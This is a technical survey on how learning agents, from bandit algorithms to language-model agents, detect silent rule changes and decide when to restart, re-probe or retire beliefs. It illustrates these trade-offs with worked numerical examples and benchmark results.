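| 3 | 1 | 25 | 15,100 | 13,000 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 11,800 | 8,500 |
| 2 | 22 | 8 | 10,300 | 5,200 |
| 1.5 | 63 | 3 | 12,700 | 3,900 |
| 1 | 151 | 1 | 20,500 | 4,600 |
| 0.5 | 293 | 0.3 | 34,400 | 7,000 |
| Never restart | 0 | 50 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

With R at 100, lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2 is worthwhile because it adds about two false alarms for each extra change caught. Lowering it again to 1.5 adds about nine, which is too many. At a threshold of 0.5, the agent catches nearly every change but still does worse than an agent that never restarts. If R is only 20, the best threshold in the table falls to 1.5, so an agent that loses less by restarting should restart on weaker evidence.

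M depends on how much the old choice loses per step in the new regime and how long that regime lasts. If the old choice loses 0.5 per step for 1,000 steps, M is 500. If the change reverses after 100 steps, M is only 50, and a restart that loses 100 does more harm than good even though the alarm was correct.

### Changes that leave the best choice alone

For many changes M is zero, because the best choice stays the same. *Best Arm Identification for Bandits with Shifting Means* (2026) studies an extreme case where payoffs can shift at every step, even in response to the agent's past choices, while one arm remains the best. The agent must then choose arms partly at random, because if it followed a predictable order, the bad shifts could always happen when it tries the best arm.

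Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, who count only changes of the best arm, proved a regret bound on that basis. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, reached a similar result independently and went further, because their method also ignores changes of the best arm that are too small or too brief to matter. They call an arm unsafe once its total shortfall from the best arm, over some interval of n steps, reaches

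√(Kn),

where K is the number of arms. Even a good algorithm may lose about this much in n steps of a fixed problem. A significant shift occurs only when every arm has become unsafe at some time since the last such shift.

In the café example, with payoffs between 0 and 1, suppose B overtakes A and leads by 0.5. A becomes unsafe after about 8 days, when its shortfall of 0.5 × 8 equals √(2 × 8). This takes about 200 days if B leads by 0.1, and about 20,000 if B leads by 0.01. If A regains the lead before becoming unsafe, the worker can ignore both changes. She also doesn't need to restart if B was so close to A beforehand that B never became unsafe, because she still has a safe place to eat.

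The worker can't observe these shortfalls without trying both cafés, so Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, occasionally replays arms it has rejected. At each step, it begins a replay of length m with probability 1/√(ms), where s is the number of steps since the last restart. After 10,000 steps, it begins a 16-step replay about once every 400 steps and a 1,024-step replay about once every 3,200. Long replays can reveal small differences. META compares arms with each other over the same period, not with their own past results, and restarts only when it has rejected them all.

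META works without advance information about the changes. Its regret is at most a constant times ln³T × Σ√(K × length), summed over the periods between significant shifts. For two arms and 10,000 steps without a shift, the bound is about 110,000 times the constant, while the largest possible loss is 10,000. The bound is therefore of little use for runs of that length unless the constant is very small. Suk and Kpotufe also describe a version with smaller logarithmic factors.

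The definition needs adjusting when the agent has infinitely many arms. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) points out that some untried arm might always be safe without the agent knowing it, so its definition considers only arms the agent has already sampled.

### When a probe should trigger a full scan

Local changes can also cancel each other out. Suppose two branch offices must use the same supplier. Supplier A is worth 0.9 to the first office and 0.3 to the second, an average of 0.6. Supplier B is worth 0.3 and 0.5, an average of 0.4. If the two offices' values swap, both offices see large changes, but the averages stay the same and A is still the better choice. Peng (2026) designed a method for this kind of problem in *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits*.

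At regular intervals, every office tries every option the same number of times, in random order. The method averages the results across offices and launches a full scan if some challenger satisfies

challenger's average ≥ current option's average − λβ,

where β is the margin of error of each average and λ is usually 2. The full scan keeps comparing the options and drops one whenever another is clearly better. The offices switch only if the scan leaves a different option as the winner.

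With β at 0.04, a challenger triggers a scan if its measured average comes within 0.08 of the current option's. If the measured averages are within their margins of error of the true ones, a challenger that has overtaken the current option will always trigger a scan, and one that trails by more than 0.16 never will. In the example, B trails by 0.2, so the offices can ignore the swap. A smaller probe takes fewer measurements but has a wider margin of error, which can lead to unnecessary scans.

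Peng's guarantee applies only if one option is always better than the others by a positive margin, and each regime lasts long enough for agents to run a probe and a scan and spread the result to all offices. The changes must not depend on what the agents do. The rewards must also reveal the difference between options, which a cracked machine's output does not.

In simulations with 249 local changes and no change in the best common option, a version with scheduled full scans had an average regret of 180, compared with about 18,000 and 19,000 for two methods that reset after local changes. Peng built this test to reward ignoring changes. In other runs, where the best option did change, regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of those changes.

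If payoffs rise and fall in a regular cycle, the wrong option can lead for half of each cycle. Peng proves that a monitor with a memory shorter than half a cycle cannot respond quickly to lasting changes without also responding to some of these temporary leads. To avoid false switches, the monitor needs a longer memory, which delays its response to lasting changes.

### The recalibration penalty

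The way an agent chooses its probes can delay recovery. In *The Silent Scholar Problem*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) simulated agents that tracked 100 independent propositions using yes-or-no evidence. Evidence supported each proposition 80% of the time for the first 500 steps and 20% of the time after that. The agents counted the evidence for and against each proposition, reducing the weight of old evidence by 0.1% per step. One agent chose propositions at random, and another chose the one with the most uncertain estimate, measured by its variance.

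Before the shift, the uncertainty-driven agent had a much lower error than the random agent. Immediately afterward, its error rose above the random agent's and stayed higher for a while. Chong and colleagues call this a recalibration penalty. They attribute it to the agent's confidence in the old regime and its focus on propositions that had become ambiguous, while the random agent spread its questions more widely.

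This focus can slow recovery. Suppose an agent tracks 100 propositions, each with a count of 5 for and 1 against, so it puts the probability of each at 83%. A single "no" raises the variance of that estimate from 0.020 to 0.026, which makes the agent ask about the same proposition again. It takes six "no" answers before the variance falls below that of the untouched propositions, and by then the agent has lowered one estimate from 83% to 42% and left the other 99 as they were. Six "no" answers about six different propositions would have lowered each of those estimates from 83% to 71% and removed more than twice as much total squared error.

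In a second test, where some propositions came up far more often than others, the uncertainty-driven agent's disadvantage was temporary. It overtook the random agent at around step 900 and kept improving. Both tests measured errors in belief and did not penalise agents for asking questions. Every proposition also changed at once, which favours broad sampling because every question is about something that has changed.

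Chong and colleagues suggest resetting the evidence count for a proposition when the answers become too surprising, but they did not test this. A low threshold could trigger resets when nothing has changed, because even in the old regime one answer in five is "no", and three in a row occur by chance once in 125 attempts.

### How much to forget

The agent can also reduce R by keeping part of what it knows. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) started from an algorithm that, on a schedule, resets the value of every action to the theoretical maximum, so the agent has to try everything again. Their partial restart instead raises each learned value by the most it could have changed. An action that looked very bad may then stay below the others, so the agent doesn't waste time on it. This requires knowing a limit on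 the total change, which is rare in practice. If the limit is very high, a partial restart is close to a full one.

They also replaced the schedule with a comparison of expected rewards. The agent measures its reward over a period long enough to learn the task. It restarts if

current reward × n < reward while learning + best reward × (n − 1),

where n is the number of such periods left. Suppose the agent earns 20 while learning, has earned 100 at its best and now earns 70. A restart pays if at least three periods remain. If it now earns 95, more than sixteen must remain. The rule assumes that relearning will bring back the best reward so far, and if the change has put that reward out of reach, the restart is wasted. Nonaka and colleagues also note that the rule cannot detect a change that leaves the agent's reward the same, which rules it out as a remedy for false calm.

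Together, partial restarts and this rule cut dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated environments and by 45% in a harder one with abrupt changes. A third method, which adjusts only the values affected by surprising results, cut it by 91% in the harder environment. But it used a different underlying learner, so the restarts may not account for the whole difference. Its performance also declined in longer runs. Each test had only five runs.

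If an old regime may return, the agent can store what it learned there. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes an algorithm that keeps separate beliefs for each regime. When a CUSUM test on its prediction errors signals a switch, the algorithm checks how well each stored regime explains the latest observations. It reloads the beliefs for the best match if the fit is good enough and otherwise adds a new regime. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) considers changes that affect only a few parts of the environment. Old observations of the other parts then remain useful even if the regime is new.

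Forgetting everything makes most sense after a large, abrupt change. Keskin and Zeevi prove that revenue losses must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) when demand can drift gradually. They also prove that their detection policy limits losses to about √T × ln T when every change exceeds a minimum size. Gradual changes can be practically undetectable, so for these they recommend steadily reducing the weight of old data.

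### Probes that can destroy the agent

So far, a bad probe has lost the agent a finite amount of reward, which it could recover. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that may face traps they cannot escape and are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment, including changing ones. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because an action that was always bad may have become good. They prove that, if no course of action gives nearly maximal reward forever, every possible event will either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

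The result concerns the infinite future, and how soon the danger matters depends on how often the agent probes. Suppose each probe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent. Its chance of survival falls to one half after about 693 probes. An agent that probes every ten steps makes that many in about 7,000 steps. An agent that probes as rarely as UCB1 tries the worse café would take about 4 × 10³⁷ steps, but it would also be extremely slow to notice a change.

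An agent can let someone else decide. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a problem in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. Careful exploration can't solve this problem, so the paper's agent asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. If what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, its average performance provably approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

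A silent regime change is difficult for this method because the agent asks the mentor when a situation looks new, and a cracked machine that runs normally looks exactly like the one the mentor approved last year. A mentor helps in this case only if the agent also sometimes asks about familiar situations, or if the mentor can observe something the agent cannot.

### Testing in simulation or through a proxy

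An agent could also try the dangerous action in a simulator, but a simulator built from old data describes the old regime. In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shop that sells out. Its sales figures don't show whether a larger order would also have sold, so without other evidence about demand, the simulator keeps its old estimate for that order. A simulator can therefore estimate the losses from a real test, but it cannot by itself show that the action's outcome has changed.

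Parikh and colleagues use the simulator to estimate the loss from each small real test, and they stop approving tests once the total estimated loss reaches a set limit. If nothing has changed, the real loss exceeds this limit by at most an amount that depends on the simulator's errors. The limit also restricts how well the agent can detect changes. For example, if each trial of a worse action loses at least 100 and the agent is allowed an expected loss of 1 at each of ten reviews, its chance of detecting a hidden change can exceed its chance of a false alarm by at most 10 percentage points.

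A simulation compared strategies on a fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. When unsold stock cost little, no strategy improved on the old ordering policy by more than about 3%. When unsold stock was expensive and demand rose at many machines without showing in the sales data, budgeted tests had a median gain of 72%, compared with 51% for updating from ordinary sales. When nothing had changed, budgeted tests cost about 2% in most cases, while a version of UCB lost 16–30% and Thompson sampling lost 87–96%. The losses for UCB and Thompson sampling may overstate the cost of exploration, because each exploring method used one setting throughout, and UCB's was chosen for the case where unsold stock cost little.

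A less harmful proxy can sometimes replace the dangerous probe, as when an inspector scans a part with ultrasound instead of dismantling it. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) mentions production-line sensors as a faster but less accurate alternative to full evaluations. The proxy has to respond to the change that matters, and someone has to confirm that it does by comparing it with the real system. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) train policies for real-world use on many randomly varied simulations and tighten the safety limits to allow for the uncertainty. This kept two real robots safe, but a new hazard may lie outside the range of variations the designer chose.

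### Tolerating missed changes

The vending machine results support tolerating some missed changes. When mistakes do little harm, or a change soon reverses, looking for the change may lose more than it saves. When demand shifted at only a few machines and unsold stock was expensive, updating from ordinary sales was enough, and the exploring strategies did worse than the old policy.

But the loss from a hidden change can grow faster than in proportion to the time that passes. Parikh and colleagues analyse an untried action that improves by D each time the agent chooses its usual one. Suppose D is 0.01 and the untried action becomes the better one at step 100. An agent that never tries it loses at least 101 by step 300 and about 2,500 by step 1,100, so the loss grows about 25-fold when the time since the untried action became better grows fivefold.

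Irreversible harm is a more basic objection, because an average allows gains in one period to offset losses in another, and a destroyed agent has no later periods. This argument applies to dangerous probes as well as to missed dangers, so it doesn't automatically favour more exploration. Suppose a probe destroys the agent with probability q, while an undetected danger does so with probability k per step. If the agent probes every n steps and danger arises with probability h per step, the chance of destruction per step is roughly

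q/n + khn/2.

This has the same form as the inspection cost, with probabilities in place of money, so the safest interval is √(2q/(hk)). With h at 0.004, k at 0.0001 and q at 0.001, the safest interval is 71 steps, and the agent has about a 24% chance of destruction in 10,000 steps, compared with about 62% if it never probed. A proxy test with a hundredth of the risk would shorten the safest interval to 7 steps and reduce the chance of destruction to about 3%. Making probes safer can therefore reduce the risk more than optimizing the schedule of dangerous ones.

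The agent can also reduce k by avoiding situations where a change would be fatal. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) treats a future situation as unsafe if the forecast change is faster than the agent can safely adapt, even if the situation is not dangerous in itself. In a simulated driving task, intervening in advance reduced safety violations mainly in the short periods around each change. This approach requires a forecast, which the operator of the cracked machine doesn't have, so the operator would have to run it more gently all the time.

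## Do language-model agents look again after a silent rule change?

Probes do not lower an agent's score in AdaExploreBench, the October 2026 benchmark in which compulsory probing did not help, so an agent that fails to look again after a change is not protecting its reward. Wang and colleagues built 256 episodes around invented decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In one, a production supervisor chooses among four responses to a work order, from keeping the current schedule to moving the work elsewhere. Each case gives eight measurements, such as the hours of labour remaining, but only three matter. The agent has to find out which three, and whether a higher value calls for a stronger or a weaker response.

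The three measurements combine in one of four ways. An additive rule takes a weighted sum, so a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. A conjunctive rule depends on the weakest of three conditions, so all of them must hold, and a disjunctive rule depends on the strongest, so one is enough. A lexicographic rule checks the measurements in order of priority and stops at the first decisive one. The agent is given the four families but not which one applies.

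An AdaExploreBench episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may test up to 16 cases of its own design and see what each response would earn. The unannounced change comes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, when a new measurement replaces one of the three that mattered and another reverses direction. Completed cases disappear from the agent's view but their payoffs stay visible, so it can see its results getting worse. This makes the benchmark easier than the inspection example, where the output figures stay normal after the crack.

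In the table below, calibrated accuracy is 0 for random choice and 100 for choosing the best response every time, with partial credit for near misses. Change recognition compares the agent's descriptions of the rule before the change and at the end of the episode with what actually changed. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the two descriptions were identical.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Distinct probes | Old probes repeated | Change recognition | Identical descriptions |
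|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 88.1 | 10.3 | 63.7 | 12.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 61.9 | 99.0 | 7.0 | 47.6 | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113.4 | 16.0 | 44.5 | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42.2 | 5.5 | 25.9 | 54.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.1 | 22.8 | 0.7 | 10.0 | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 33.3% |

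Six of the models were clearly above chance before the change. They lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it, and over the last two batches each was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level.

In 36.3% of the 2,037 eligible episodes, the agent described the rule identically before and after the change. Some of these agents may never have known the part that changed, since only 23.8% of the earlier descriptions named exactly the right three measurements. Llama-3.1-8B changed its description more often than GPT-6-Luna, but its revisions were mostly wrong.

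### What the controls rule out

The table shows how many points of calibrated accuracy each model gained or lost in the three control versions of the test. In one, the rule never changed; in another, the completed cases stayed in view; and in the third, the agent had to probe before every batch. Gemini-3.8-Flash had no control runs.

| Model | No rule change | Evidence supplied | Compulsory probes |
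|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | +0.6 | +4.7 | −7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +14.7 | +17.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +12.9 | −3.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | +6.1 | +16.4 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +2.2 | +15.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.1 | +15.9 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.6 | +5.7 | −4.1 |
| Average | +5.3 | +10.3 | −1.4 |

The paper's headline averages, which exclude Qwen3.5-9B, are +6.2, +9.4 and −2.0. Whether or not that model is included, telling an agent to probe more is not enough to solve the problem. GPT-6-Luna went from 23 to 68 probes per episode, and its accuracy fell. In the last column, all three losses were statistically significant, but none of the four gains was.

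The experiment did not force the agents to repeat their old tests, which is the most direct way to check whether a rule still holds. When probing was compulsory, the seven models repeated an average of 6.6 old tests per episode, up from 4.4, but some still repeated only about two. Within a given model, episodes with more repeated tests tended to have better descriptions of the change (a rank correlation of 0.37). This could be because repeating tests helps, or because agents repeat tests once they suspect a change.

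Wang and colleagues suspect the quality of the probes but did not measure it. They base this suspicion on the contrast between compulsory probing and supplied evidence, which could also reflect the number of examples the agents had. By the last batch, an agent that could see its completed cases had 88 extra examples, while compulsory probing added at most 45 for any model.

Supplying the evidence improved the agents' accuracy but did not make them better at working out what had changed. Average change recognition across the seven models was 22.6 without the evidence and 20.7 with it. The agents may simply have matched new cases to similar recent ones. Compulsory probing raised change recognition by about 3 points but slightly lowered accuracy.

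In one of the scheduling episodes, GPT-6-Sol ran a good probe but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The model had correctly learned that a falling production rate on the assigned line called for a stronger response, but after the rule change a stronger response was needed when the rate was rising. The model tested two cases that differed only in this measurement. When the rate was rising instead of falling, the payoff of a mild response dropped from 0.67 to 0.51 and that of a stronger one rose from −0.08 to 0.12, as a reversal would produce. In the next batch, when the rate was falling steeply, the model still chose the strongest response and earned −0.33, when a mild one would have earned 0.5. Its final description correctly named the new measurement but kept the old direction for the production rate. More probes are of little use to an agent that misinterprets them this way. Information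 self-locking is a similar problem, in which an agent's weak use of answers removes the reward for asking.

### When experience goes out of date

AdaExploreBench hides an agent's completed cases by default, but most deployed agents keep a record of what worked. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to such agents when a tool changes silently. The study used a small calendar, task list and mail client, each built in two versions that differ in one detail. In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash schedules a meeting and lists the participants under "attendees", as the calendar requires. The calendar then renames this field "guests". The definition that comes with the next request shows the new name, but the agent writes "attendees" again. The calendar accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting with no participants, and the agent tells the user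 that it has scheduled the meeting. Without the earlier task, the same model writes "guests" and succeeds.

The full study covered six models and 12,624 episodes. Every agent faced the same final tasks. The only difference between conditions was whether the agent had first completed a similar task on the current version of the service, on the other version, or not at all. The agent could always find the documentation with one search and read back what the service had stored.

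| How the agent could learn of the change | No experience | Current experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool definition lists the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Only the documentation lists it | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| A number changes its meaning, and the documentation explains it | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| A number changes its meaning, and the documentation doesn't explain it | 63% | 100% | 23% |

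In the last row, for example, priority 4 might change from lowest to highest while the documentation gives only the range, 1 to 4. Experience helps there while it is current, but an agent whose experience is out of date does far worse than a novice.

Experienced agents rarely looked again. When only the documentation listed the new field, every novice searched it before writing anything, while at most 6% of experienced agents did so in any setting. But missing searches cannot explain the first row, where the definition in front of the agent already shows the change. When a changed field or value was in plain view, experienced agents still used the old one in 69% of runs, so the first error comes from stale memory. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noted that a field was no longer listed but used it anyway because it had worked before.

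Whether the error lasts depends on whether the agent later checks the result. In runs with complete documentation and typed tool definitions, agents that used the old form recovered in 94 of 97 cases when they read back the stored result, and in 1 of 184 when they did not. This comparison partly reflects differences between models, since Qwen3.8-Flash read back every result and three others never did. Stronger evidence comes from adding something to the task while keeping the model the same.

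| Added to the final task | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| A version number and a notice of the update | 50% | not tested |
| An instruction to read the documentation, among the general instructions | 29% | not tested |
| The same instruction, next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% |
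| The service returns what it stored after every write | 79% | not tested |

An announcement barely helped, so a lack of reason for doubt does not fully explain why these agents failed. An instruction to look worked only if it was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Reading back the result worked whether or not the documentation contained the answer. With complete documentation, the agents still used the old form first in 84% of runs, then found and fixed their mistake. Reading back raised the number of model calls per task from 2.9 to 6.5 with complete documentation, and from 3.1 to 10.6 with incomplete documentation.

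Some agents did not use the evidence even when they received it without asking. Xu and colleagues found that in 59 of the 77 failures in the last row of the table, the service had returned a record showing the wrong result and the agent had not written again.

Agents with out-of-date experience did worse the more earlier tasks they had completed. Their success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten, and searches fell from 4% of runs to none. Out-of-date experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation. It also lowered success, by 20 to 30 points, when the agent relied instead on its own notes, on retrieved parts of them or on a saved script.

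Agents can also learn to check from a history. When the researchers wrote the earlier task and included a step that read back the result, the agents copied that step and 88% succeeded. An evaluation that used such histories would hide most of the problem. The study was limited to one changed detail at a time, and each run ended after a single task on the new version, so it can't show how long an agent would keep making the same mistake.

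### Choosing which belief to check

Checking every result is expensive, so an agent needs a way to decide which of its beliefs to check. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, propose a method called EnvProbe. The agent keeps a list of beliefs about its surroundings, such as whether a door is locked or a tool is available. A probe reveals the true value of one of them and uses up one step that the agent could have spent on its task. Before each step, EnvProbe adds up four scores between 0 and 1 for every belief:

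- how important it is to the task;
- how closely the next planned action depends on it;
- how long ago the agent last checked it, reaching 1 after ten steps;
- how unsure the agent says it is.

The agent checks the belief with the highest total if that total reaches a threshold and the agent has probes left, then corrects the belief and plans again. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and the agent is certain of a belief that its next action does not involve. If the belief has the highest importance, it scores 1 just after a check and reaches 1.5 five steps later, so the agent checks it again even though nothing has cast doubt on it. Under the same conditions, a belief with an importance of 0.4 can reach only 1.4, so the agent may never check it.

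Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in three simulated worlds whose state changed during the task. Their main measure was the share of the agent's beliefs that were correct at the end. In a world of tools that depend on one another, the share was 43.1% with EnvProbe and 31.3% with probes at regular intervals. In two spatial worlds, where doors and objects could change without any action by the agent, the shares were 34.1% and 30.3%. Choosing what to check made much less difference in the spatial worlds, whose changes are the most like a hidden crack.

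The scores contributed unequally. In the tool world, removing the importance score lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 27.1%, removing the dependence score lowered it to 31.0%, and removing the time since the last check lowered it to 40.5%. Removing the agent's stated uncertainty raised accuracy to 48.8% but lowered the share of tasks completed from 20.5% to 8.2%, because steps used to improve the agent's picture of the world can't be used for the task.

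Stated uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which beliefs an agent should recheck. An agent that checks only the beliefs it is unsure of can't find errors it is confident about. If it has ten wrong beliefs and is confident in eight of them, it can correct at most two. An agent in false calm is confident in the belief that has become wrong, so it wouldn't recheck that belief under this policy.

The evidence for EnvProbe is mixed. In one comparison on the spatial tasks, agents that never probed ended with 38.7% of their beliefs correct, compared with 34.1% for agents using EnvProbe. The two figures may come from different sets of runs, because the results for the uncertainty-based policy also differ between comparisons. Agents may also have learned more from ordinary actions than from the probes that replaced them. In the tool world, where EnvProbe had its largest advantage, the scoring program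 counted none of its probes as having corrected a wrong belief. Song and Cai attribute this to a limitation of the program, but the source of the gain remains unclear.

### Retiring a rule that has failed

EnvProbe checks single facts. An agent may also need to revise a general rule, and how it stores the rule can make this harder. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents repeated attempts at 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, a method called EvoTest turned an untested guess into an instruction in the agent's prompt to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. In a run with another set-up, Claude Opus 5 concluded that more valuable gems were impossible and kept making the ones it knew.

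The benchmark included stronger models than the other experiments in this section, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. After a worse attempt, agents set a new personal best on the next one 22% of the time, compared with 33% for people. The human figure comes from the best three of the 21 to 30 people who played each game, so it overstates how well people in general do. The hidden rules stayed fixed, so these results concern exploration that stops too early, not failure to notice a rule change. Li and colleagues suggest linking each stored rule to the observations behind it, so that an agent can recheck those observations and revise the rule.

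EvoBelief, a system that Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, describe, works in this way and adds formal tests. Each rule states that under a certain condition, a certain action has a certain result. The language model itself does not change. A rule goes through several stages:

1. A failed prediction, or an unknown that matters to the next decision, leads the system to propose one or more possible rules.
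2. It tests them against later events or with experiments of its own, and fixes in advance what would count for and against each one.
3. A rule may guide the agent's plans once observations from at least two episodes, involving different objects, support it. The event that suggested the rule is not enough.
4. When a counterexample turns up, the system narrows the rule to the cases that still support it. If too little support remains, the rule loses its influence on plans but keeps its record.
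5. If repeated counterexamples leave it with no support, the system retires it.

The test for a silent rule change used a small grid world with a locked door, three keys and a box in the far room. For the first 20 episodes only the blue key opened the door, and for the next 20 only the green one did. The red key matched the door's colour but never worked. In the conjunctive version, the agent could lift the box only with empty hands and the door shut. In the two-stage version, the key only unlocked the door, and the agent had to open it with empty hands. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the percentage of episodes they solved before and after the switch.

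| Version | Same model, no learned rules | WorldEvolver, an earlier learning system | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 48 / 50 | 20 / 27 | 83 / 78 |
| Conjunctive | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62 / 95 |
| Two-stage | 2 / 0 | 7 / 17 | 78 / 82 |

EvoBelief often does better after the switch because it has to learn everything from scratch during the first 20 episodes. On three new sets of layouts, fixed before the runs, it solved 63% of episodes before the switch and 76% after. The model without learned rules solved 2.5% before the switch and none after.

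In one run, an experiment in episode 5 supported the rule that the blue key opens the door, but the rule was refuted in the same episode because it ignored whether the door was locked. The agent then used a more precise rule from episode 6 to episode 20. That rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, which reopened the question. The agent succeeded again in episode 24 by combining experiments with the model's own guesses. In episode 26, five episodes after the first failure, an experiment confirmed that the green key now worked.

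Ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, show that the experiments were essential. Without them, EvoBelief solved 0.8% of episodes before the switch and none after, compared with 70% and 88% for the full system on the same layouts. Requiring independent support for each rule made no clear difference. A version that trusted a rule after its first success solved 68.3% of episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full system. One success is strong evidence in this world because the same action always has the same effect. The requirement might matter more where outcomes are partly random. None of the reported variants kept using rules that had failed, so the results don't show how much retiring those rules contributed.

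EvoBelief can also retire a rule that is still correct. An early version for a plant-growing task worked out which soil nutrients the plants needed, but dropped the rule after nothing grew in a plot with the right nutrients. Growth also requires a seed, and the system could not see whether the plot contained one. Partly for this reason, that version completed none of its six test tasks. Wang, Yuan and colleagues note that worlds with random effects would need statistical tests instead of fixed counts, which would bring back the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes.

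EvoBelief has a more basic limit in dealing with false calm, because it runs an experiment only if no accepted rule already answers the question. An accepted rule therefore prevents the deliberate tests that could show it is wrong, and the system reconsiders the rule only when it fails in ordinary use. The key switch caused such a failure at once, because the door stayed shut. If the blue key had still opened the door but had begun to damage the lock, every prediction about the door would have been correct, and the system would have had no reason to look again.

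### What should start a new round of exploration?

Earlier work on reinforcement learning treated when to resume exploring as a separate design choice. *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pislar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that switch between an exploring mode and an exploiting mode, whereas most agents mix a little exploration into everything they do. A blind switch ignores what the agent has observed. For example, it may happen after every 100 steps of exploitation, or with a probability of 1% at each step. An informed switch happens when a signal meant to represent the agent's uncertainty passes a threshold.

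The signal they concentrated on is the value promise discrepancy, which compares what the agent expected some time ago with what it has received since. In the form that *A Non-Monolithic Policy Approach of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives, it is

discrepancy = | V(k steps ago) − discounted rewards since then − γ^k × V(now) |,

where V is the agent's estimate of all future reward and γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1. If the rewards match the forecast, the three terms cancel out.

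The operator's sound machine earns 100 a day, and γ is 0.99, so the estimate of all future reward is 100/0.01, or 10,000. Over ten days the discounted rewards come to 956, and the estimate at the end, discounted by ten days, is 9,044. These add up to the original 10,000, so the discrepancy is zero. After the part cracks, the machine still earns 100 a day and the operator's estimate is still 10,000, so the discrepancy stays at zero, although running the machine now loses 400 a day on average. The discrepancy changes only when the machine fails and costs 5 million, and by then the information has lost most of its value.

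Lowering the threshold does not solve this, because an intact machine and a cracked one give the same signal. A more accurate forecast does not help either, because the better the operator predicts the daily output, the smaller the discrepancy becomes, whatever the condition of the part. A trigger that depends only on surprise can respond to the falling payoffs in AdaExploreBench or to a door that stays shut, but not to a calendar that accepts a request and drops the participants, because the agent sees nothing unexpected.

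The adaptive version of the method is partly protected because it adjusts its sensitivity to keep the agent switching at a chosen average rate. An agent with a flat signal therefore still explores at about that rate, but at moments unrelated to the danger, as with a blind switch. EnvProbe's use of the time since the last check and the instruction in *Experience Rot* to read back every result also work when nothing surprises the agent.

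Even a slow blind trigger helps a lot when the danger is silent. A cracked machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day. An operator who relies on the surprise trigger alone will never inspect it before it fails. Adding a 1% chance each day of inspecting it for no particular reason raises the chance of an inspection before the failure to about 99%.
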